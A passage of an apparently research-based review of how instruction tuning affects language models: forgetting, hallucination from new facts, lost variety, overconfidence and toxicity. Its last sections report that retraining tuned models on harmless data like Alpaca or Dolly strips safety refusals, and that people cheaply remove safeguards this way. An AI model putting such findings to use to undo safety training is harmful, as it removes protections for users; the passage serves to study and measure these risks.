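Tuning mostly improved the skills that the dataset covered. CoT, whose answers include written reasoning, raised the maths score from 14.5 to 40.0, and Code-Alpaca improved coding. Self-instruct, written by base GPT-3, lowered all five scores. The maths scores are based on 200 questions and have standard errors of about 1.4 to 3.5 points, so Code-Alpaca's one-point loss in maths could be chance.

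Wang and colleagues suspect *forgetting*, in which training on new material damages an ability the model already had. Many abilities depend on the same weights, but the loss measures performance only on the examples in the dataset. If a change to the weights improves short English answers but damages reasoning in Finnish, the loss on a dataset without Finnish does not reflect the damage. Most of the twelve datasets contain little step-by-step reasoning and little text in languages other than English.

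However, a change in answer format can look like forgetting. Tuning on SuperNI cut the BIG-Bench Hard score from 39.3 to 4.5 when the prompt included examples with written reasoning before each answer. The scoring program searches for the words "So the answer is" and treats the entire response as the answer if they are missing. SuperNI's short training responses may have taught the model to stop using the expected format.

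Wang and colleagues also ran BIG-Bench Hard without written reasoning. At 7B, tuning on SuperNI raised this direct-answer score from 32.2 to 37.4 but cut the score with written reasoning from 33.0 to 3.3. The tuned 7B model could evidently still do many of the tasks. At 13B, the direct-answer score also fell, from 37.1 to 9.4, so the loss was not limited to written reasoning.

The drop in TydiQA score from 43.2 to 23.5 after training on GPT4-Alpaca is also ambiguous. The prompt includes a passage that contains the answer, so the model does not have to remember it. TydiQA is scored with F1, which penalizes extra words, and GPT4-Alpaca's long responses may have taught the model to add them. Training on Open Assistant, which has conversations in many languages and even longer responses, lowered the score to 33.4. Response length cannot be the only cause, though, because Alpaca's responses are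 much shorter and training on it lowered the score to 31.1.

Better base models gained less from tuning. The full mixture raised MMLU by 13.3 points at 7B, 7.0 at 13B, 3.1 at 30B and 0.5 at 65B. More pretraining also reduced the gain, and LLaMA-2 13B, pretrained on twice as much text as LLaMA 13B, gained only 0.3 points.

Those figures come from prompts without solved questions. With five solved questions in the prompt, tuning still raised the 7B model's score by 13.3 points, so its gain did not come only from learning the test's format. The 65B model's score fell by 2.5 points. Tuning also lowered its BIG-Bench Hard score from 58.1 to 54.4, but raised its maths score from 50 to 59.

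### New facts and false statements

Training responses often contain facts that the base model never learned. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested whether learning these facts makes a model generate more false statements (*hallucinations*) about other subjects.

To find out what PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, knew, the researchers first asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, giving 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as "unknown" if none of the answers was right, and as "highly known" if the most likely answer was right every time. For example, the model's most likely answer always named the founder of Science of Mind, but none of its answers placed Benedict in Hubbard County. About 36% of the facts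 were unknown and 24% were highly known.

Gekhman and colleagues then trained copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the models had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown facts did almost no harm. By 50 passes the models had learned everything, and accuracy had dropped. A simple formula fits the results well:

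accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned, and u is the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned. When u rises by 10 percentage points, predicted accuracy falls by about 0.8 points.

The damage was greatest when every training fact was unknown. In that case, accuracy on highly known questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. A model trained for just as long on highly known facts scored 98.4%, so long training alone was not the cause. The errors also spread to other types of question. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming company founders.

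Developers can avoid most of this harm by stopping early or removing unknown facts. They can also replace the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this replacement on a dataset in which half of the facts were unknown, and it removed most false answers but also some correct ones. At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the model with ordinary labels.

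The previous study used only one model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. As the smallest Qwen model learned 8,000 new facts, its accuracy on facts it already knew fell by about 15 points from a peak of 93%. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

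Gekhman and colleagues had suggested that models forget because they get into the habit of answering without the necessary knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with invented facts, some about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes instead of names. The realistic names caused forgetting that grew with the number of facts. For example, after learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model could make mistakes about Milan. The codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million facts, though a general habit of guessing should have developed equally in both cases.

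New facts therefore seem to interfere with facts about things the model represents similarly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding from earlier work that once a model has learned a new fact, it is more likely to produce the words of the answer even in unrelated contexts.

The effect is smaller with ordinary instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues tuned the smallest Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, and its accuracy on held-out facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. That was 7.4 points below the highest accuracy in any of their runs.

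Tuning can also reduce false statements. Ouyang and colleagues tested models on tasks, such as summarization, where the response should use only information in the prompt. GPT-3 made up information in 41% of its responses and InstructGPT in 21%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of true answers rose from 28% for GPT-3 to 52% for the supervised-only model and 71% for InstructGPT. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% for GPT-3 to only 27% for the supervised-only model, then to 69% for InstructGPT. The supervised-only model became more truthful mostly by giving uninformative answers, and nearly all the useful improvement came with the later training.

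### Does tuning teach anything new?

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) argue that instruction tuning on public datasets adds neither knowledge nor skills. They tuned LLaMA-2 and other base models on datasets such as Alpaca, Dolly and LIMA, using LoRA or full fine-tuning. They then used GPT-4 to score the responses for factuality, helpfulness and other qualities.

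Models tuned with LoRA differed from their base versions mainly in the first 5% of each sentence. Training them on datasets 52 or 326 times larger barely improved their scores. Full fine-tuning changed word choices throughout the response, and the responses were less factual. A model tuned with LoRA on 1,000 general examples scored higher than one fully tuned on 326,000. It even did better on medical questions than a model fully tuned on 52,000 medical examples.

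Ghosh and colleagues traced many errors to the training data. Reviewers marked false or unhelpful phrases, then looked for training examples about similar ideas that could have supplied them. They found such examples for 87% of 1,000 phrases from fully tuned models, but for only 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models. One model, asked about the largest and shortest English words, reused phrases from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. These links rest on the reviewers' judgement, and researchers would have to retrain the models without those examples to confirm them.

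The length of the training responses also contributed to errors. Responses in the LIMA dataset are long and detailed, and a model tuned on them sometimes started with correct facts and then invented more to fill out the answer. When the researchers had GPT-4 shorten the responses, the tuned model became more factual and more helpful, though its answers had less depth.

The broader claim is open to doubt. Ghosh and colleagues used the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for both methods. LoRA usually needs a higher one, so their LoRA models may have stayed close to the base model partly because they had learned less. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments on new facts, LoRA gave little protection against forgetting. Ghosh and colleagues also say that their findings may not hold for data designed to teach step-by-step reasoning. Wang and colleagues' CoT dataset, which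 is data of this kind, raised maths scores by 25.5 points even though the base model's prompt already contained eight worked solutions, and a gain that large is hard to explain as a change of style.

### Small constraints on wording

A tuned model can also keep an ability but fail to use it when the request changes slightly. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave models 40 requests for explanations, advice and analysis, with and without a minor restriction. The eight restrictions included avoiding commas, bullet points or the word "the". GPT-4o compared the two responses to each request and scored how thoroughly each covered the topic.

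| Model | Change, base version | Change, tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11% | −17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8% | −26% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +7% | −48% |
| GPT-4o mini | | −31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | | −35% |
| OLMo 3 7B | | −38% |
| Qwen3 30B | | −38% |

All seven tuned models gave answers that were 17% to 48% less thorough under the restrictions. The effect on base models was small and inconsistent, and banning bullet points improved the answers of two. Ten human evaluators, who did not know which response was which, found similar losses in the three tuned models they assessed.

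The restricted responses were shorter and contained only about half of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones. When bullet points were banned, responses kept 89% of their length but only 58% of their claims.

The models could usually write longer answers under a restriction if they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer without commas or without "the". Llama's rewritten answers were 96% as long as the originals, compared with 49% when it had to follow the restriction from the start. The figure rose from 52% to 91% for Mistral and from 13% to 59% for Qwen. Activations at the end of the prompt also predicted the length of the response in tuned models, but not in base models. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that tuned models rely on a few response templates and switch to a much briefer kind of answer when a restriction rules out the usual one.

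They attribute this to instruction tuning, but most of the tuned models also had preference training. Mistral-Instruct, which other researchers class as supervised only, lost the least and was closest to its base version. That would fit a largely preference-driven effect, though one model is weak evidence. The base models also started with much lower scores, about 6 out of 10 compared with 8 or 9 for the tuned models, so their scores had less room to fall. Under restrictions, tuned Llama and Mistral still scored higher than their base versions, but tuned Qwen scored lower.

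A test that scores each response separately can miss most of the drop. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the measured drop for Llama was 3.5% when responses were scored separately and 23.4% when the judge saw both together. Ordinary instructions from businesses can have similar effects. Qwen's average response fell from 448 words to 113 when it was told to leave out openers such as "Certainly!"

### Forgetting under reinforcement learning

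InstructGPT's results suggest that reinforcement learning damages ability more than supervised training does, but newer work suggests the opposite. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods in language models and robot-control models. When both methods reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from the base model's, measured by KL divergence.

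A hypothetical example shows why supervised tuning might change a model more than reinforcement learning does, even if both models end up always answering correctly. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly in one style with probability 0.6, correctly in a second style with probability 0.1, and wrongly with probability 0.3. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer can remove the wrong answers and keep the balance between the two styles, giving probabilities of about 0.86 and 0.14. The KL divergence from the base model is then log(1/0.7), or about 0.36. If a supervised dataset uses only the second style, training pushes that style's probability towards 1, and the divergence approaches log(1/0.1), or about 2.3.

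InstructGPT may differ because its reward came from a model of human preferences. That reward can keep rising as responses move further from the original style, whereas the reward for a maths answer stops rising once the answer is correct. Ouyang and colleagues also did not compare the two methods at equal performance. They found that a much stronger penalty for drifting from the base model did not restore scores on SQuAD and DROP, which suggests that this drift does not explain every loss.

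Supervised training can also keep a model close to its earlier version. Kaplan and colleagues used *self-distillation*, which saves a copy of the model early in tuning and adds a penalty to the training loss when the model's predictions move away from the copy's. This reduced forgetting of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones. Updating only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model learned almost no new ones.

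Both methods also reduced forgetting on Alpaca. Accuracy on held-out facts ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training, compared with 79.5% after standard tuning. An automatic judge rated the self-distilled model's responses slightly better than the standard model's, and the attention-only model's slightly worse. Much of the forgetting therefore comes from how far supervised training shifts the model, and developers can limit that shift.

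### Losses that better data removes

Tuning on a broader mixture removes losses that come from a missing type of example. In Wang and colleagues' 65B model, tuning on ShareGPT alone lowered the TydiQA score by 25.2 points, while the full mixture lowered it by 0.2. Human-written and academic data lowered the coding score by 2.3 points, but adding three datasets with responses from OpenAI's models, one of them about code, turned this loss into a gain of 2.5. The 13B model tuned on the full mixture scored higher than its base model on every test in the table above.

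Tuning on each of the three datasets that Wang and colleagues tried at 65B lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score, by 2.3 to 3.7 points. On TydiQA questions without a passage, which the 65B model had to answer from memory, tuning on the full mixture also lowered its score from 18.1 to 13.3. Longer answers or forgotten facts might explain part of that drop.

Removing facts that the base model does not know from the tuning data avoids another kind of loss. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta applied this idea when instruction-tuning Llama 3, by choosing examples that fit what the model had learned in pretraining. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suggest training on requests with many different restrictions to reduce the sensitivity to wording, but they have not tested this.

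Developers also need the right measure for choosing a mixture. GPT-4 preferred the responses of the 13B ShareGPT model to those of an older OpenAI model 70.5% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the full mixture. Across the 13B models, this preference rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a response. A developer who relied on the preference rate would choose ShareGPT, although the full mixture scored 13.5 points higher in maths and 15.1 points higher on TydiQA.

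## Variety, confidence and range of voices in the output

Tuning can change a model in ways that accuracy scores don't measure, even if its accuracy stays the same. The model may suggest the same name to everyone opening a café, sound equally sure of its right and wrong answers, or get worse at writing in some dialects.

### Measuring variety

Researchers measure variety by sampling many responses to one request and comparing them. One measure counts distinct phrases, usually sequences of one to five words, with a correction for length. Another compares meaning, using a separate model to turn each response into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs. Ten rewordings of one joke would score high on distinct phrases but low on variety of meaning.

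For short answers, a simpler measure is the chance that two samples match, C = Σₓ p(x)². The effective number of answers is 1/C. A model that gives five café names equal probability has a C of 0.2 and five effective answers. If it gives one name a probability of 0.8 and the other four 0.05 each, C is 0.65 and the effective number is about 1.5.

Training on one good response per request can reduce variety. Suppose that, when asked for a film, half of all people would suggest a comedy and half a thriller, and the dataset contains a comedy. The loss on that request is lowest when the model gives the comedy a probability of 1, and the same would be true of the thriller if the dataset contained that instead. In both cases C rises from 0.5 to 1.

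Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give a formula for the average of C over repeated training runs on fresh data:

E[C(q)] = C(p) + V + ‖b‖² + 2p·b

Here p is the distribution of human answers, q is the model's, b is the average difference between them, and V measures how much q varies from run to run. In the film example, b is zero and V is 0.5, so V accounts for the whole rise. The last term can be negative, so supervised training can also leave a model's answers more varied than people's.

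A real model also learns across requests, so it can pick up variety from a dataset with different answers to similar requests. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap in C must close as the model approaches the distribution its training data came from. But that distribution may be narrow if all the responses come from one chatbot.

### Which stage narrows the output

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared supervised tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then trained it further with reinforcement learning from human preferences. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After reinforcement learning, the summaries of a given post were much less varied in both phrasing and meaning. Summaries of different posts also became slightly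 more alike.

A stronger penalty for drifting from the supervised model reduced variety further. On general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between the two kinds of model, possibly because their measures suit short texts. Their results suggest that reinforcement learning reduces variety, but the study did not measure the base model's variety, so it is unclear how much supervised tuning had already removed.

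In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks from Olmo 3 models with 7 billion weights, including the base model. The table gives the change in semantic variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Olmo 3 version | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
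|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | | | −7 | 93% |

Supervised tuning caused the largest loss of variety in both versions that had it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions to the sources of their training data. Think learned from about 2.3 million responses by only two models, while the Instruct data came from more sources. But Instruct's supervised training started from Think's supervised model, so its 38% loss remained after it had regained some of the variety Think lost. Training the base model directly on the Instruct data would be a cleaner test of the explanation.

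RL-Zero kept most of its variety, so reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards need not narrow the output much. Its versions were also far less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of grade-school maths problems, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. To estimate how much, the researchers measured variety again among correct responses only. Less than 10% of the loss remained on one coding test, compared with 57% to 64% on maths and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

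The remaining loss of variety makes it less useful to sample 16 answers and take the most common, which is one way to improve accuracy. This method raised the base model's maths score by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers were nearly all the same. In story writing, Think's variety of phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge model still chose its stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

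### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks require unpredictability. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested base Llama 3.1 and several tuned versions, including the Tülu 3 models saved after each training stage. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7. The base model also chose 7 most often, but its choices were much more even. Among the tuned versions, the supervised-only model made the most even choices and Meta's own tuned version made the least even.

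The models also played two games against a program that had access to the probability of each move. In rock-paper-scissors, the program played whatever would beat the model's most likely move. In hide and seek, it searched the model's most likely hiding place. The table gives the model's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points. A perfectly random player would score 0 in the first game and about 71 in the second.

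| Game and model size | Base | Supervised only | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | −21.6 | −25.4 | −34.9 | −40.1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 |
| Hide and seek, 8B | 33.8 | −18.2 | −50.0 | −55.2 |
| Hide and seek, 70B | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 |

Supervised tuning accounts for a fifth to a third of the total loss in rock-paper-scissors and for more than half in hide and seek. DPO accounts for most of the rest. Although a program can generate a random number when it needs one, a model that bargains for a user may need to be hard to predict.

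In the smaller poetry test, people compared four-line poems by three 70B models on four topics. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant one. People's overall preferences tracked pleasantness more closely than originality, which may explain why preference training favours pleasant poems. West and Potts left the supervised-only model out of this test, so the results don't show which training stage made the poems less original.

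### Do different models give the same answers?

Switching between models will not restore variety if many of them converge on the same ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, with 50 responses per model to each request. In its main results, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

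Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues had used responses to unrelated requests as their baseline, and the similarity of such responses is naturally low. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs also exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

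The river example partly holds for newer models. Of 750 responses from 15 such models, 80.5% used a river to describe time, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Karouzos and colleagues had concluded that changes made when a model is used cannot solve the problem alone, but they had tested only one such change, stopping the model from reasoning before it answered.

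*Artificial Hivemind* does not compare training stages in its main results, so those results do not show that instruction tuning in particular makes answers similar. Shared pretraining text could also be a cause.

### Confidence

A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer may also be overconfident. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

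*Expected calibration error* measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Researchers group answers by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighting each by the group's size. Suppose a model's average confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.20 in a group of 100 answers. The model gives another 300 answers at 95% confidence and gets 285 of them right, so that group has no gap. The overall error is 0.20 × 100/400, or 0.05.

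Pretraining encourages calibration. If a word comes next 80% of the time in some context, a model that gives it probability p has an average loss of −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 0.8. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are also well calibrated about the meaning of their answers to open-ended questions, and traces this to the training loss.

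*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their released tuned versions on MMLU, testing the tuned versions with and without the chat template. The first three columns give calibration error.

| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template | Accuracy, base → tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
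| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% → 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% → 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% → 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% → 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% → 74.5% |

Every tuned model was more accurate than its base model but worse calibrated. Most of the loss of calibration appeared even without the chat template, so the chat format was not the main cause. However, the tuned models had been through their developers' full training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one stage.

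In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used trivia questions with free-form answers to test versions of Olmo 2 saved after successive training stages. They found that every training method they examined harmed calibration. Supervised tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so the harm at that stage may come from the data. A typical dataset gives the right answer without expressing doubt, whether or not the base model knew it. This explanation would fit the finding by Gekhman and colleagues that training on unknown facts leads to more false answers, but the calibration studies did not test it.

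Benchmark scoring may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know", so training for high scores encourages guessing.

### Repairing confidence

One way to reduce overconfidence is to change only the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question and an answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models' average confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's, by 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers asked. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average. This might overstate the benefit, since lowering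 an overconfident model's confidence in every answer would also reduce the error without helping the model tell right answers from wrong ones.

*BaseCal* uses the base model to score confidence in the tuned model's answers. The tuned model writes an answer, the base model computes a probability for each token, and the average of these probabilities is the confidence score. This cut the calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.173 to 0.031 on the TriviaQA dataset. On the harder SQuAD questions, the error fell from 0.526 but was still 0.296. A version that needs less computation trains a small matrix to convert the tuned model's final internal state into the base model's, and it worked nearly as well in most tests.

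Tan and colleagues' method doesn't require questions with known answers, but developers who have them can often do better by rescaling the tuned model's own probabilities. On SQuAD, rescaling reduced Llama's error to 0.091.

Tuned models seem to retain some of the base model's information about uncertainty. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in base models' activations that corresponds to confidence. Steering along that direction also changed the confidence that tuned models stated in all three model families tested. Tuned models' overconfidence may therefore come partly from failing to use information they still have.

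### Whose opinions the model can express

Researchers sometimes use language models to simulate survey respondents, which requires a realistic range of opinions. Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models on questions from three large surveys, including the World Values Survey. They divided the chance that two of a model's answers matched by the same chance for human answers. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective answers as the humans. Three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9.

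After further supervised training on enough human survey responses, all four models had median ratios close to 1 on every survey. Supervised training can therefore widen a model's range of answers when the data contains a wide range. The experiment did not include base models, so it cannot show whether instruction tuning had narrowed that range.

A model can also match the spread of people's answers while misrepresenting their views. If 70% of a group supports a policy and 70% of the simulated respondents oppose it, C is 0.58 for both and the ratio is 1. To test representation, researchers would need to compare the answers themselves, group by group. Earlier studies cited by Skobelev and colleagues found that simulated respondents could match overall averages while flattening differences between individuals and groups.

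Karouzos and colleagues also found that the Think version of Olmo 3 lost 78% of the base model's semantic variety on PRISM, a dataset that covers contested topics. They could not determine which viewpoints had disappeared, or whether the remaining responses still took different sides in similar language.

### Writing about minority groups, and in their dialects

Methods for reducing toxicity can also limit who a model can write about. Welbl and colleagues found in 2021 that these methods made their model worse at predicting ordinary text, especially text about marginalised groups or in their dialects. The model got worse at predicting even positive text about these groups, because filtering with a biased classifier also removes harmless examples. Xu, Pathak and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year.

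Welbl and colleagues did not test instruction tuning, so their results do not establish that it has the same effect. It could, since some developers also use classifiers to screen the responses in their tuning data. A model might also learn to refuse harmless requests that mention a minority group. But supervised tuning leaves the pretraining data intact, and a tuning dataset with good writing about these groups might help.

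Researchers could test this directly by measuring how well a base model and its supervised-only version predict text about different groups and in different dialects. Tuning often makes a model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary documents, so they would need to check whether the loss rises more for minority groups than for others. They could then add or remove classifier screening and retrain.

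### Toxic examples for moderation tools

Developers of moderation tools need examples of hate speech for training, and collecting and labelling real ones is expensive. *ToxiLab* (2024) tests whether open models can write such examples. With prompts alone, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B produced usable hate speech at least 85% of the time, Falcon-7B at most 30%, and the two LLaMA models at most 10%. Gemma-7B refused to write any hate speech, but it produced usable political examples at least half the time.

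The refusals make sense for a model that cannot check why someone wants hate speech, but they also block a legitimate use. Supervised tuning does not always lead to refusals, since Vicuna had no preference training and still complied. Some low success rates may also reflect poorly written examples rather than refusals.

The researchers then used LoRA to train Mistral on real harmful text. They trained classifiers on the examples it generated and measured their F1 scores. Training Mistral on a mixture of hateful, violent and sexual text raised the hate speech classifier's F1 from 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.63 using examples from GPT-4. For sexual content, F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.84, but for self-harm, which was not in the mixture, it fell from 0.56 to 0.54.

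## What happens when a tuned model is tuned again

People who download a tuned model often train it further, for instance to improve its German or to have it answer a company's customers. This retraining can change how the model handles abuse and dangerous requests, even though the data is usually harmless and few people intend that change.

### Toxicity after one pass through Dolly

Hawkins and colleagues retrained the tuned Llama and Gemma models from their first comparison, along with two of Microsoft's Phi models. They used LoRA for one pass through Dolly's 15,000 pairs, which contain no deliberately toxic material. The table gives the percentage of toxic outputs on the same 2,400 prompts as before. Microsoft has not released base versions of the Phi models.

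| Model | Base | Tuned | Tuned, then Dolly | Severe prompts only, before → after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 7.8 → 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 → 11.9 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 | 1.5 → 14.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 1.1 → 10.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | | 3.5 | 6.6 | 6.3 → 10.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | | 3.9 | 6.4 | 6.8 → 11.1 |

Gemma-2B went from about 26 toxic outputs to 211, well above the 120 or so from its base model. Gemma-2-2B lost nearly all the improvement that Google's tuning had brought. Only Llama-2 barely moved. (The paper's text puts its drop at 0.1 points, but the results for the separate prompt sets add up to the 5.8% in the table.)

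Hawkins and colleagues suggest that retraining may make a model forget its safety training, in which case its toxicity should drift back towards that of its own base version. They also suggest that the new data may set the level of toxicity, in which case different models retrained on the same data should end up at similar levels. Their results fit the second explanation better. The six models' toxicity ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before retraining on Dolly and from 5.8% to 8.8% after it. Llama-2 has the most toxic base version of the four but ended up the least toxic, while Gemma-2B has the least toxic base version but ended up the most toxic. Llama-2's toxicity may have changed little because it was already close to the level that training on Dolly produces. This evidence is weak, since it comes from only four base models and a single pass through one dataset.

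### Versions that people share

Hawkins and colleagues also tested twelve retrained versions that other people had published on Hugging Face, two popular ones for each of the six models. A version's stated purpose did not reliably predict its toxicity. An "uncensored" Llama-2, trained to refuse less, produced toxic text for 10.0% of prompts, compared with 6.3% for Meta's version. A Gemma-2-2B retrained with the same aim did so for 0.8%, only slightly more than Google's version at 0.6%. Retraining a Gemma-2B for customer support more than doubled its rate, from 1.1% to 2.4%.

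Two versions of Llama-3.1, one for German and one for Chinese, did not differ credibly from Meta's model over all the prompts. On the severe prompts, the German version was lower than Meta's model (5.7% against 7.2%) and the Chinese version was higher (10.2%). The largest rise, from 3.5% to 10.0%, was in a version of Phi-3 whose name refers to ORPO, a method of preference training.

Hawkins and colleagues could not explain these differences because they did not know exactly what data or methods the makers had used. None of the twelve versions came with published safety results, so a person choosing among them had only the description to judge by.

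### Harmful requests after harmless training

Retraining can also weaken refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained two tuned models with five passes through ordinary Alpaca examples, then sent them harmful requests. They averaged the results over two runs. Random guessing would score 25 on MMLU.

| Retraining | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful requests answered | Llama: MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B: harmful requests answered | Qwen: MMLU |
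|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6 | 7.3% | 74.3 |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0 | 63.6% | 69.7 |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0 | 57.9% | 50.6 |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2 | 4.5% | 74.2 |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3 | 9.1% | 71.7 |

The 75.4% is a striking figure for 100 harmless examples, but the same training lowered Llama's MMLU score by almost 14 points, and with 5,000 examples the score was close to chance. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of ability as mild next to the loss of safety. We think training that does this much damage is weak evidence about careful retraining. The LoRA rows are closer to common practice, and in them the loss came later and depended heavily on the model.

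In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated such an experiment to see how much chance affects the results. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on Dolly and on an equally large part of Alpaca, with five random seeds each, and gave the tuned models 440 unsafe instructions. Compliance rose substantially in every case, but the amount varied. After four passes through Dolly, two Llama runs that differed only in their seed complied with 73% and 82% of the instructions.

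The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to the base versions. If the researchers used those, the models had little safety training to lose, and the rise shows that fine-tuning on Dolly taught them to comply. The finding about seeds holds whichever versions were used.

Fraser and colleagues also distinguished compliance from toxicity. When asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner, the Llama model trained on Dolly wrote a mild remark about the economy, which Perspective scored at 0.04 for toxicity, while the Mistral model wrote a list of real insults, which scored 0.90. The compliance test counted both as fulfilling the request. This may be why removing refusals from Gemma-2-2B left its toxicity nearly unchanged.

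Fraser and colleagues cite several studies in which people set out to remove a model's safeguards by further training and succeeded cheaply.

### Why safety is lost

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations from earlier work for why further tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Safety training may act mainly on the first few tokens of a response, as Qi and colleagues found, or on a small part of the weights. Further training may move the model back towards its pretrained behaviour, which was learned from far more data. Or the new data may resemble the old safety data closely enough to overwrite its effect.

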